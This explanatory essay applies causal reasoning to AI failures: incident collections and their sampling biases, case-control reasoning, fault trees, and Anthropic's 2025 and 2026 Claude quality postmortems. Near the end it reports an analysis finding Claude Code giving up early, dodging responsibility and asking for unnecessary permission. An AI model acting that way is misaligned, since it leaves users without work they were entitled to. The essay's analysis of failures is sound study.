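J. L. Mackie, whose house fire needed oxygen as well as a short circuit, had a name for causes of this sort. In *Causes and Conditions* (1965), he called such a cause an *INUS condition*, an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient for the result. The lack of a culture order fits the description:

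- It was insufficient, because the model flags some patients with no orders at all if their vital signs are bad enough.
- It was a necessary part of this particular combination, if an order at noon would have pushed his score past six.
- The whole combination of mild signs, no order, version 1's weights and a threshold of six was sufficient for him to be missed.
- The combination was unnecessary, because the model could have missed him in other ways, for example if he had been much sicker but the laboratory had filed his results late.

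His mild signs, the weights and the threshold are INUS conditions by the same reasoning, so the definition doesn't single out one of them as the cause. The hospital's sepsis rate is not an INUS condition, because the formula doesn't use data about other patients. His score would still have been 5.4 in a hospital with half as much sepsis. Even if version 1 does worse in hospitals with many cancer patients, the patients it misses there may not be the ones with cancer.

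At a threshold of six, version 1 failed to flag most cases at Michigan before they met the criteria for sepsis. It tended to give high scores only after doctors had begun to act, and it tended to rank patients less well in hospitals where more of them were very ill. A hospital deciding whether to replace version 1 needs little more than these general patterns. But they describe groups, and the totals don't show whether the model missed this man because there was no order, because his signs were too mild for any model, or because his results came late, since the 1,709 patients probably include some of each.

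The hospital can answer part of the question from his record. His scores show for certain that a threshold of five would have produced an alert, and the hospital could recalculate them as if a culture had been ordered at noon. It would be much harder to find out whether a nurse who had seen seven false alerts for every true one would have acted on his alert, or whether he was one of the 60% who received timely antibiotics without one.

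## Patterns across collections of AI incidents

The sepsis researchers had records for every patient, including the many for whom nothing went wrong. People who study failures in other AI systems often have records of only the failures. They collect incident reports, sort them by cause and count the reports for each cause.

*Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) looks for patterns across 150 incidents in compound AI systems, which combine several components, such as a language model and a search tool. Its counts help identify what tends to break, but readers can easily draw conclusions from them that they don't support.

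### 150 incidents, 23 kinds of failure

Of the 150 incidents, 97 came from the public post-mortems and issue trackers of 12 open-source projects, such as LangChain and LlamaIndex, which developers use to connect language models to other software. The other 53 came from anonymised company reports, which Paul and Nandy gathered between January 2024 and December 2025.

They included an incident only if it involved at least two interacting AI components, it had a documented root cause, and either users had noticed it or it had triggered a call to an engineer on duty. They excluded incidents with external causes, such as a cloud provider's outage, unless the AI system's design had made the outage worse.

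Two researchers then read each report independently using open coding, making up labels as they read instead of starting from a fixed list. They noted where the failure began, how it spread, how and when somebody detected it, and its root cause. Afterwards they grouped the labels into 23 failure modes in five categories.

| Category | Incidents | Share | Most common failure mode |
|---|---|---|---|
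| Retrieval | 38 | 25.3% | Search index out of date or mismatched (16) |
| Generation | 31 | 20.7% | Invented answers based on poor documents (12) |
| Tools | 29 | 19.3% | One slow tool holding up everything else (10) |
| Orchestration | 28 | 18.7% | Endless retries or loops (9) |
| Integration | 24 | 16.0% | Data changing type between components (8) |

The most common failure mode is called index drift. A retrieval system uses an embedding model to turn each document into a list of numbers, which it stores in an index. When a user asks a question, the system turns that into numbers too and fetches the documents whose numbers are closest. At one company, a scheduled job rebuilt the index with a new embedding model, while the software that handled the questions kept using the old one. The average similarity between questions and fetched documents fell from 0.78 to 0.41, where 1 is a perfect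 match. The language model wrote fluent answers from irrelevant documents for nine days, until a user complained.

About half of the incidents (51%) were silent in this way. Silent failures took 4.2 days to detect on average, compared with 12 minutes for crashes.

### Who got into the collection

Paul and Nandy conclude that compound systems fail in ways that their individual components do not. Their incidents illustrate this well, but can't show what share of all AI failures comes from the connections between components, because their collection excluded failures in single-component systems. The leading cause differs in collections with other inclusion criteria. Paul and Nandy cite a study of 705 user-reported failures in open-source language models, 45.7% of which came from the environment and infrastructure. They also cite a study of 156 serious incidents in services that run AI models,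 60% of which came from the software that runs the models. All three sets of figures could be accurate, since each describes a different collection.

Similarly, the rule about external causes removed most cloud outages, so a manager can't use the table to decide whether to worry more about outages or index drift.

Requiring a documented root cause probably also distorts the counts. Suppose that 100 retrieval failures and 100 orchestration failures occur, and that engineers find and write up the cause of 80 retrieval failures but only 40 orchestration failures. The collection would then contain twice as many retrieval failures as orchestration failures, although both are equally common. Paul and Nandy describe orchestration failures as the hardest to diagnose, so the collection may well underrepresent them. Silent failures could be included only if somebody eventually noticed them, so their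 true share may be higher than 51%.

### Other people's root causes

The same requirement meant that the coders worked from conclusions that earlier investigators had reached. Like the robot company's engineer and inspector, those investigators may have stopped their inquiries at different points. Paul and Nandy leave organisational failures, such as too few staff on call, out of their taxonomy, so a structural explanation in the original report would not appear in their table.

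Earlier investigators can also be wrong. Paul and Nandy describe an incident in which a confidence threshold passed between a Python program and a TypeScript one, and rounding changed it from 0.85 to 0.85000000000000001. A strict equality check then failed, and the system silently dropped 23% of its results. But both languages normally store such numbers in a 64-bit format that represents those two decimals as the same number, so the check could not have failed for this reason. The two would differ if the longer one had one fewer zero, so this may only be a misprint. But if the engineers did misdiagnose the fault, the coders would still have put it in the same category, because they had only the report.

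The coders agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If they calculated it over the 23 failure modes, they gave the same label to about 85% of the incidents and disagreed on about 23, more than the 16 incidents in the largest mode. They also reached 0.84 only after two rounds of reconciling their labels, so we don't know how well two people who hadn't done this would agree on the same reports. Other teams have also found it hard to agree on causes. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, reports agreement of 0.67 on failure modes, measured on a similar scale, and considers this too low for firm conclusions.

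### The same 40% with three different meanings

Even with perfect labels, the table would leave out something an engineer needs. It gives the share of failures that had a certain condition, such as a mismatched index. An engineer who is deciding whether to rebuild an index wants to know how often systems fail after a rebuild, which is the rate of failure given the condition. Bayes' theorem connects the two:

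$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{rebuild}) = P(\text{rebuild} \mid \text{failure}) \times \frac{P(\text{failure})}{P(\text{rebuild})}.$$

A collection of failures can supply only the first term on the right. Suppose a company's systems run for a total of 100,000 days and fail on 150 of them. On 60 of those days, or 40%, somebody had rebuilt the index within the past week. Whether this is alarming depends on how often people rebuild indexes when nothing goes wrong. Here are three possibilities.

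| Days with a recent rebuild | Failure rate on those days | Failure rate on other days |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 40,000 | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| 80,000 | 0.075% | 0.45% |

In the first row, failure is six times as common after a rebuild. In the second, it is equally common with or without one. In the third, it is six times as common *without* a recent rebuild, perhaps because a fresh index prevents more failures than it causes. A study of the 150 failures alone would report 40% in all three cases.

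The company would not have to examine all 100,000 days to find out which row it was in. It could pick 300 days at random from those without a failure and count the recent rebuilds. In the first case it would find about 30, and comparing the odds of a rebuild on the two kinds of day would give

$$\frac{60/90}{30/270} = 6.$$

Epidemiologists call this a case-control study and use it for rare diseases, where following a whole population would take too long. It gives the ratio but not the failure rates themselves. To calculate those, the company would also need the total number of days.

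A ratio of six would still not prove that rebuilding causes failures. Perhaps engineers rebuild the index when the company's documents have changed a lot, and it is the changed documents that cause the trouble. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends a measure called the E-value for judging such worries. For a risk ratio $RR$, it is

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR \times (RR - 1)}.$$

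The E-value for a ratio of 6 is about 11.5, so a hidden factor could explain the whole association only if it multiplied the chances of both a rebuild and a failure by at least 11.5. That would be a very strong confounder, but a weaker one could still explain part of the ratio.

Paul and Nandy say that retrieval failures have a "2.3x multiplier" on later generation errors in their collection. It is plausible that a language model makes more mistakes when it gets irrelevant documents, but calculating the multiplier requires the rate of generation errors when retrieval works. They don't give that rate, and it can't be estimated from their collection. An incident without a retrieval failure is included only because something else went wrong, often in generation, so generation errors are far more common in these incidents than in ordinary use.

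### What mileage adds

Companies that test self-driving cars in California report both their mileage and their disengagements (occasions when a car leaves autonomous mode), which makes it possible to calculate disengagements per mile. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, analysed these figures for four companies from December 2017 to November 2019.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles |
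|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate per mile, because it drove about 2.7 million miles while Zoox drove about 98,000. Using monthly mileage, Pan and colleagues also found that Cruise's rate fell by about 7% a month and Pony AI's by about 14%, while Waymo's showed no clear change.

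The rates don't prove that Zoox had the worst software, since it may have tested on harder streets. The number of disengagements also depends partly on when the human driver takes over, and it leaves out dangerous moments when nobody did. Still, the comparison is between rates, and an investigator can then examine differences in streets and drivers.

For AI agents, which carry out tasks by using other software, Pan and colleagues suggest counting task-hours or tool calls instead of miles. They would use incident reports without such counts only to classify causes. Paul and Nandy's collection lacks these counts. They say their companies' systems handled a range of query volumes, but don't give the number of queries.

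### How an incident becomes public

Another problem with collections that rely on news reports is that an incident must meet several conditions before anyone can count it. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists six: the harm must be detectable, somebody must recognise it as an AI failure, a record must survive, the record must reach somebody who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition.

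An incident must pass all six filters to reach the database, so its chances of passing each one multiply. Suppose one kind of incident has a 90% chance at each filter and another has a 50% chance. The database would then include 53% of the first kind and fewer than 2% of the second, so the first would appear 34 times as often even if both were equally common. These percentages are invented, but the framework ranks incidents by how easily they pass the filters, and sudden, dramatic harm to English-speaking consumers is near the top.

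It is hard to compare companies by their number of incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) links OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, and warns that databases built on media coverage overrepresent large, English-speaking firms. OpenAI also has an enormous number of users, so its total could reflect its size or fame as well as its safety. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of failures by AI agents, gets its largest block of records from a single research site, so the site's research topics affect which failures look common.

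### Guessing causes and saying so

News reports also rarely give a technical cause. The AI Incident Database, which collects alleged harms and near-harms involving AI, depends heavily on such reports. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) proposes that experts infer the causes and record how certain they are.

The coder starts with the system's goal, such as translation, which the reports nearly always mention. She then looks up earlier incidents involving systems with the same goal to see what technology they used, and infers what this one probably used. From this and her own expertise, she works out the likely technical causes, such as training data that represent some groups badly. She links each label to a passage in the reports and marks it "known" if she is nearly certain, or "potential" if she is less certain.

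By November 2022, coders had labelled 41 incidents, about 12% of the database, and marked 51% of the labels as only potential rather than known. That percentage understates the uncertainty about causes because it includes labels for goals, which are easier to identify. The published averages imply 304 labels, of which 148 were known and about 49 were for goals. If all the goal labels were known, only 39% of the labels for technologies and causes were known.

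This is less misleading than a table that treats every root cause as equally certain. A reader can count only the known causes, or see how far the ranking changes when the potential ones are included. One weakness of the method is that coders learn from earlier labels. If one coder guesses that a translation error came from skewed training data, the next coder will find that guess when she looks up similar incidents. After a few rounds, "skewed data" could become the most common recorded cause of translation errors mainly because somebody thought of it first.

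### Drawing a fault tree

Engineers often use a *fault tree* to show how the causes of a failure combined, which a list of causes doesn't show. The failure goes at the top, with the events that could produce it below. These events are joined by OR gates, where any one event is enough, or AND gates, where all of them must occur.

For the grocery robot, the top event could be "the robot blocks the crossing for more than ten seconds". A jammed wheel motor ($W$) would be enough to cause that. Otherwise the robot would have to halt for a false object ($F$) or a lost positioning signal ($P$), and the remote operator would have to reply slowly ($R$):

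$$\text{blocked} = W \text{ OR } \big((F \text{ OR } P) \text{ AND } R\big).$$

Engineers look for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that produce the top event. Here they are $W$ alone, $F$ with $R$, and $P$ with $R$. Faster replies would therefore prevent two of the three, while better camera software would prevent only one.

Engineers usually draw fault trees to find out what could go wrong. Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2026), in *Actual causality in fault trees*, use them to explain failures that have already happened, by applying Halpern and Pearl's theory of what makes one event an actual cause of another. An investigator still has to establish from the robot's log which events in the tree happened.

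Drawing a fault tree for each of a thousand incidents would take experts a very long time. *Root Cause Analysis of AI Safety Incidents* (Mylius, 2024) proposed having language models read the reports and suggest possible causes. A model can do this quickly and may suggest causes that a tired analyst would miss. Choosing correctly between AND and OR gates is harder. Researchers at the University of York tried GPT-4, now an old model, on the failure logic of aircraft systems and found that it sometimes ignored instructions about how to treat backup components. They point out that a wrong AND makes people trust a backup that doesn't exist, while a wrong OR makes the system look more fragile than it is. News reports often lack the facts needed to choose between the two, however good the model is.

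In *Facilitating Fault Tree Analysis with Generative AI* (2026), the model has a smaller role. A human analyst builds the fault tree, and the model only proposes further sub-causes, which the analyst accepts or rejects.

Mylius went on to develop the AI Incident Tracker, according to MIT FutureTech's profile *Simon Mylius*. The tracker uses language models to classify incidents from the AI Incident Database. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small test comparing eight models with two experts on ten incidents. Before discussing their answers, the experts agreed only weakly about how severe the harm was, with a score of 0.31 on a variant of kappa. On causes, every model agreed with the experts' eventual consensus more closely than the experts had initially agreed with each other.

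The test measures only whether a model's answers match those an expert would give from the same report. If the report leaves out the real cause, the two can match and both be wrong. The questions about causes were also broad, such as whether the harm was intentional and at what stage of the system's life it arose, and none required identifying a technical fault.

### What a pile of failures is good for

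Some claims about failures can be supported without knowing how often the failures occur. One well-documented case is enough to show that a routine index job can spoil a system's answers for nine days without setting off an alarm. Sixteen cases of index drift make it unlikely that this was one team's bad luck, although Paul and Nandy's company reports come from only a few organisations. An engineer who reads about these cases can start comparing the quality of search results before and after each rebuild. This check takes little enough work to be worth doing whether such failures follow one rebuild in a hundred or one in ten thousand.

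Collections also suggest hypotheses that researchers can test elsewhere. Paul and Nandy built a test system with six components and designed one artificial fault for each of their 23 failure modes. They ran each scenario 100 times with and without each of several safeguards. One safeguard, the circuit breaker, cuts off a component after five errors in thirty seconds so that the others stop waiting for it. It reduced the average number of components a failure reached from 3.8 to 0.4.

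Unlike the collection, the experiment had a comparison group and kept the rest of the system the same. The result is good evidence that circuit breakers limit the spread of failures in that system, but it doesn't show how often the faults occur in other systems. Every fault came from the taxonomy, so the experiment didn't test any kind of failure missing from the 150 reports.

### What the records would need

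*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reviewed how regulators and databases handle incidents and found that they don't agree on what to count. The AI Incident Database includes near-harms, while the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" requires actual harm. Nobody has settled whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and the answer could change how failures rank in any table of frequencies.

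No widely used system collects near misses in AI, although aviation has long had confidential reporting of them. Near misses help explain failures because they include cases where the same fault occurred but something stopped it. *The Agent Incident Registry* notes that people seldom report safeguards that worked. Without those cases for comparison, it's hard to tell what was different when a safeguard failed.

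Records also often lack context that an investigator would need, such as the software version, the user's inputs and recent changes to what the system could do. The tools the agent had access to are unknown for all 487 records in *The Agent Incident Registry*. Some of this information is private, and logging all of it creates risks for users, so Sidhu and colleagues don't expect every record to be complete.

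They propose a reporting template with fields for the model version, how the organisation had set the system up, and any suspected technical or organisational causes. The person reporting must mark each date and number as known, estimated or unknown, much as Pittaras and McGregor's coders did with their labels. Coders working from such reports would have less to guess. The template has a field for how many users the incident affected, but none for how many used the system without trouble. The company running the system usually has that number, and *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* recommends working directly with such companies to get it.

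## Claude's decline in quality in August 2025: tracing faults through software

Paul and Nandy's coders had to rely on root causes that other people had found. A company that runs its own AI system can look for the cause itself, because it has the software, the servers and a record of every change. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, had to do this in late summer 2025, after weeks of complaints that Claude's answers had got worse. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), which Anthropic published on 17 September, attributes the decline to three separate faults in the software and servers that run the models.

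### Complaints without a pattern

The first complaints came in early August, and Anthropic found them hard to distinguish from the complaints it normally gets. The software developer Simon Willison remarked in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that complaints of this kind often turn out to be unfounded. By late August, they were so frequent and persistent that Anthropic opened an investigation.

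Claude comes in several models, of which Haiku is the smallest and Opus the largest. The three faults affected different models at different times.

| Fault | Models | Began | Repair | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | From 4 September | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August | Over by 28 August for Opus, 2 September for Sonnet | Not published |
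| Compiler fault | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | 25 or 26 August | 4 September for Haiku, 12 September for Opus | Not published |

The jump from 0.8% to 16% followed a routine change on 29 August to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers. The change accidentally sent many more requests to the wrong servers. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong server. The fault was much rarer for customers who reached Claude through other companies. At its peak, it affected 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service, and on Google's it affected fewer than 0.0004%.

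Anthropic's routing was also "sticky", so follow-up messages usually went to the same wrong server as the first request. Suppose 1,000 people each have a 20-message conversation, and 0.8% of the messages, or 160, go to the wrong server. If those messages are scattered at random, about 150 people get one or two bad answers each and may not notice. If whole conversations go to the wrong server, 8 people get only bad answers, and the other 992 see no problem and don't understand the complaints.

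Meanwhile, the other two faults were causing foreign characters or broken code for other users. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic's staff didn't at first connect them with the load-balancing change, which was standard.

### Short requests and long windows

A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Its context window is the number of tokens it can take into account at once. In August 2025 Anthropic was preparing to offer a window of one million tokens and had configured some servers for it. From 5 August, some short requests to Sonnet 4 went to those servers by mistake, and the answers were worse.

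Engineers fixed the routing rules so that short and long requests went to separate groups of servers. They began deploying the fix on 4 September and finished deploying it on Anthropic's own platform by 16 September.

### How a model picks a token

To understand the other two faults, it helps to know that a model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token it could write next, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. This draw is called *sampling*.

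Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France is". The model might assign "Paris" a probability of 96%, "located" 2% and "a" 1%, with thousands of other tokens sharing the last 1%. To avoid nonsense, the software chooses only from the most probable tokens, keeping just enough of them for their probabilities to total at least a threshold such as 99%. Here it would keep three. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the software should always choose "Paris".

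On 25 August, engineers misconfigured servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. As a result, a feature for speeding up the calculation occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should almost never appear. A few people who asked questions in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and some programs contained obvious syntax errors. Engineers reversed the change on 2 September.

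### The patch that hid a second fault

A *compiler* translates code into instructions for a chip, often rearranging the calculation to make it faster. The third fault involved XLA, the compiler for TPUs, and had begun to develop months earlier.

In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the software sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero. They wrote a workaround and only later traced the problem to rounding. The model calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the chip natively uses 32-bit numbers, which are more precise, and the compiler had converted only some of the steps to 32-bit.

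Here is a simplified example of how that can lose a token. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.4123. One step uses the exact figure and sets 0.4123 as the minimum probability for keeping a token. The next step uses 16-bit numbers, which are about 0.002 apart near this value, so it rounds the token's probability to 0.4121 and discards the token.

In late August the engineers installed new sampling code that fixed the rounding problem, and they removed the December patch because they thought it was no longer needed. But the patch had also been hiding a fault in approximate top-k, a shortcut the software used to find the most probable tokens quickly. The shortcut was supposed to make small mistakes only among the least probable tokens, where they hardly matter. On TPUs, under certain conditions, it returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token. If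 it dropped "Paris" in the example above, the software would have to choose from "located", "a" and the other remaining tokens.

### From symptom to mechanism

The compiler fault was hard to catch because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Whether it failed depended on which operations ran just before or after, whether the engineers had switched on debugging tools, and the batch size, which is the number of requests a server processes together. Since a batch can include requests from several people, one person's answer could go wrong because of how many others were using Claude at that moment.

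Comparing platforms helps locate a fault like this. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, made by Amazon, NVIDIA and Google. If a symptom appears only on Google's, the cause is probably something only those servers have. Users' reports also helped, especially those that described a specific oddity instead of a general decline.

The engineers' most convincing step was to write a *reproducer*, a short program that runs approximate top-k without the rest of the system and shows the error. It gave wrong results on a TPU and correct ones on an ordinary processor. This is a much purer use of Mill's method of difference than the sepsis researchers could manage, because the code stayed the same and only the chip and the compiler's translation for it changed. Anthropic sent the program to the engineers who had developed the algorithm.

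Anthropic first saw the fault in Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the new code there on 4 September. It then noticed complaints about Opus 3 that fitted the same fault, and rolled back the code there on 12 September. Its engineers couldn't reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4, but they rolled back the code anyway as a precaution. *Model output quality* (2025), an earlier notice on Anthropic's status page, had listed Sonnet 4 among the affected models without qualification. The rollback on Sonnet 4 was sensible, but it isn't evidence that the model had the fault, because the engineers had no failure to compare with its behaviour afterwards.

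The engineers eventually dropped the shortcut because they found that the exact calculation no longer slowed the system as much as it once had.

### Why the tests missed the faults

Before releasing a change to all users, Anthropic runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, checks some answers by hand and tries the change on a small group. These tests missed all three faults.

Evaluations can miss a fault like this partly because the model often recovers from a single bad token. If the fault drops "Paris" and the model writes "located" instead, it can continue "in the north of the country, and its name is Paris", and still be marked correct. Noise can also hide the fault. If a benchmark has 1,000 questions and the model normally gets 80% of them right, chance alone will typically move the score by about 1.3 percentage points from one set of questions to the next. A fault that ruins 0.8% of the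 answers lowers the score by at most 0.8 points, so a single run can't reveal it. The routing fault was even harder to catch in advance because it depended on how live traffic reached the servers. For this reason, Anthropic has promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems.

These were silent failures, like Paul and Nandy's index drift. The servers returned an answer with the usual success code, and no alarm went off. Such failures also occur outside Anthropic. *Ekka* (2026) examines 70 reports of silent errors in publicly available software for running language models. The most common symptom, at 44%, was text that looked fine but scored worse on standard benchmarks.

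Privacy rules also slowed the investigation. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read users' conversations, particularly those not sent in as feedback. The failed conversations were on record, unlike the grocery robot's positioning signal, but the engineers could not freely open them. These rules protect millions of people who never encountered a fault, and they made each reported example much more useful.

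### Parts, activities and missing arrows

Whether Anthropic found the mechanisms depends on what counts as a mechanism. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking About Mechanisms*, define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting state to a final one. Entities are the parts, and activities are what the parts do. In one of their examples, pneumonia disappears because of what penicillin does, not because of penicillin as such. They wrote about molecular biology and neurobiology, and left open how far the idea applies elsewhere.

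They also say that a complete description of a mechanism must have no gaps from start to finish. In a mechanism A → B → C, each arrow stands for an activity, and if we can't say what that activity is, the explanation has a gap.

By this standard, the compiler fault is the best explained of the three. The shortcut drops the most probable token, the sampling step draws from the remaining tokens, and an odd word appears in the answer. One step is still unexplained, because Anthropic doesn't say in the postmortem why the shortcut goes wrong at some batch sizes and not at others. The explanation of the routing fault has a much bigger gap. A short request reaches a server configured for long ones and the answer is worse, but Anthropic doesn't say what the server did to make it worse. The engineers could repair the routing without publishing the reason, or perhaps without knowing it.

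Machamer and colleagues also say that a mechanism works "always or for the most part in the same way under the same conditions". The compiler fault fits this description, even though the same prompt failed only some of the time, because the conditions also included the batch size and the neighbouring operations. Once the engineers held those constant in a small program, they could reproduce the error whenever they wanted.

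The removal of the December patch is a difficult case for some theories of causation. The patch had stopped the fault from reaching users until engineers removed it. Philosophers call this double prevention, because one event prevents something that would have prevented the effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, theories that require a continuous physical process between cause and effect don't count it as causation. Theories based on interventions do, because putting the patch back would change the answers. An investigator would surely want to list the removal as a cause, at least so that engineers check what else an old patch is doing before they remove it.

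### Was the rollback a fair test?

Engineers can test whether new code is to blame by reversing the change, which they call a *rollback*. Better answers after a rollback support the conclusion that the new code was at fault only if the rollback is an intervention, a change that affects the outcome only through the suspected cause. In the same encyclopedia entry, the philosopher James Woodward sets out four conditions that an intervention must meet. Let $X$ be whether the suspect code is running, $Y$ the quality of the answers, and $I$ the rollback.

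- $I$ must be the only cause of $X$, so the rollback alone must settle whether the suspect code runs. While Anthropic was still installing the routing correction, whether a request met the fault also depended on which server it reached.
- $I$ must not affect $Y$ by a route that avoids $X$. A rollback fails this condition if it also restarts overloaded servers, and the restart improves the answers.
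- Nothing that causes $I$ may affect $Y$ by another route. A surge in demand might make the answers worse and also push engineers into a rollback. When the surge passed, the answers would improve, and the rollback would get the credit.
- $I$ must leave the other causes of $Y$ as they were, apart from those through which $X$ has its effect. If engineers repair something else on the same day, this condition fails.

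Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of the theory of structural causal models, instead defines an intervention as replacing one equation in the model and leaving the others unchanged. For the grocery robot, this would mean replacing the equation for the operator's reply time with $R = 5$. His definition doesn't specify how anyone would bring this about. Woodward's conditions are more useful to someone reading a company's list of changes, because each one gives them something to look up.

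Several of Anthropic's rollbacks may not meet these conditions. In its first public notice, which Willison quoted, Anthropic attributed 56.5 hours of poor answers from Opus 4.1, ending early on 28 August, to a "rollout of our inference stack". Those dates match the ones Anthropic later gave for the corrupted output. The inference stack is all the software that runs the model, and a new version of it can contain many changes. If engineers removed the whole new version, the rollback showed that something in it caused the poor answers, but not that the wrong configuration did.

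Both faults affected Sonnet 4. Engineers reversed the corrupting configuration on 2 September and began to correct the routing on 4 September, so a fall in complaints about the model that week would not show how much each repair had contributed. Demand may have changed too. *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), written by a user, points out that the company had introduced new usage limits on 28 August, and suggests that it may have degraded the answers on purpose to save capacity.

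Anthropic denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand. Demand could still have affected quality unintentionally, because the compiler fault appeared only at certain batch sizes, and batch sizes can change with the number of people using the system. The fault might have become rarer when usage was low, even before anyone repaired it.

A company can avoid most of these problems by sending the same prompts in the same hour to two groups of servers that are identical except for the suspect code. Any surge in demand would then affect both groups. For a month, the routing fault sent some short requests to the wrong servers while others went to the right ones, so Anthropic could have made a similar comparison, but it published no such figures. The reproducer is better evidence than any of the rollbacks because it tested the shortcut when nothing else was changing.

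### The complaints of spring 2026

The following spring, users complained again, this time mostly about Claude Code. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* named three changes to the product and said that the underlying service had not been affected:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default for how long the model thinks before it answers, because some users had waited so long that the program seemed frozen. It restored the old default on 7 April.
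- On 26 March, engineers tried to save time by deleting the model's old reasoning when a user returned after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software deleted it again at every later turn, and the model became forgetful and repetitive. They fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction that limited most final answers to 100 words and the text between steps to 25. It removed this on 20 April.

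Anthropic made the change of 4 March deliberately, after internal tests had shown slightly lower intelligence with much shorter waits. It now calls the change the wrong tradeoff. The deletion bug resembles the faults of 2025, since it passed every review and test and took over a week to trace. Two unrelated experiments hid it from Anthropic's own staff, who were often using a different version of the program from the public.

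Anthropic gave evidence about the word limits of a kind missing from the 2025 account. Its engineers removed lines from the instructions to see what difference each one made, a technique called *ablation*, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. This comes close to meeting Woodward's conditions, because the ablation changed only the instructions and kept the model fixed. Anthropic had introduced the word limits on the day it launched Opus 4.7, so a rise in complaints that week could have been due to either. However, Anthropic mentions a drop on only one of many evaluations, and some of those will fall by chance. Finding the same drop in two models makes chance less likely.

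The 2026 account is less detailed in other ways. It has no figures for how many requests or users each change affected. Anthropic also says it "believes" that the deletion bug made some users reach their usage limits faster. This is plausible because the bug forced the system to process the same text again, but Anthropic describes no test of it.

Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip company AMD, analysed more than 6,800 of her company's Claude Code sessions, according to TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks*. Cases where the model gave up early, dodged responsibility or asked for unnecessary permission rose from none in early March to about ten a day. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied under the name bcherny that part of her analysis was probably mistaken. Claude Code had stopped storing the model's reasoning in the files she used,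 so reasoning that was only hidden would seem to have disappeared. That objection doesn't apply to her count of early stops. Cherny also accepted that the launch of Opus 4.6 in February would have affected how much the model thought. Anthropic did not include that launch among the three causes it named in April.

The main alternative explanation was once again a shortage of computing capacity. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported that Anthropic denied this. Some users told Fortune (2026) that they felt "gaslit" by the company's response.

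### Checking from outside

Outsiders couldn't check either account because they had no access to the servers, the list of changes or the routing records, and Anthropic had removed each fault by the time they read about it. The user who complained about the new limits had asked for change logs, exact rollout times and the share of requests sent to each server. Eight days later Anthropic published dates and some percentages, but not the records behind them.

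Researchers have developed ways for outsiders to detect that a model has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses the token probabilities that some services return with their answers. These can reveal even a single step of extra training, but the paper found that only 23% of the services it could reach through one large marketplace returned them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) needs only the answers. It looks for prompts where a tiny change in the model leads to very different output, then sends them again later. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) checks whether a company is running the model it claims to, but it focuses on models that anyone can download, and Claude isn't one of them.

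These methods could easily have missed a fault that affected 0.8% of requests. If a monitor had sent 100 independent prompts in mid-August, there would have been a 45% chance that the fault affected none of them. The monitor would also have needed measurements from before 5 August for comparison. Even then, it could have shown that the answers had changed, but not whether the cause was a compiler or a decision to save money.

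### How much of the decline?

Engineers can make an exact copy of a piece of software, which they can't do with a patient or a wet street. They can then run the copy a thousand times and change one setting without harming a user. This is why Anthropic could make an unusually strong general claim, that approximate top-k returns wrong results on TPUs under certain conditions. Anyone with the reproducer and the same compiler version could test this claim.

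It is much harder to say how much of the decline that users reported was due to the three faults. If fault $i$ affects a share $s_i$ of requests and lowers the quality of each by $h_i$ on average, and the faults rarely hit the same request, then

$$\text{total decline} = s_1 h_1 + s_2 h_2 + s_3 h_3.$$

Neither of Anthropic's accounts contains enough to calculate the total harm, because neither gives both the share affected and a measure of harm. The 2025 account gives the share for only one fault, and the 2026 account gives something like a measure of harm for only one change.

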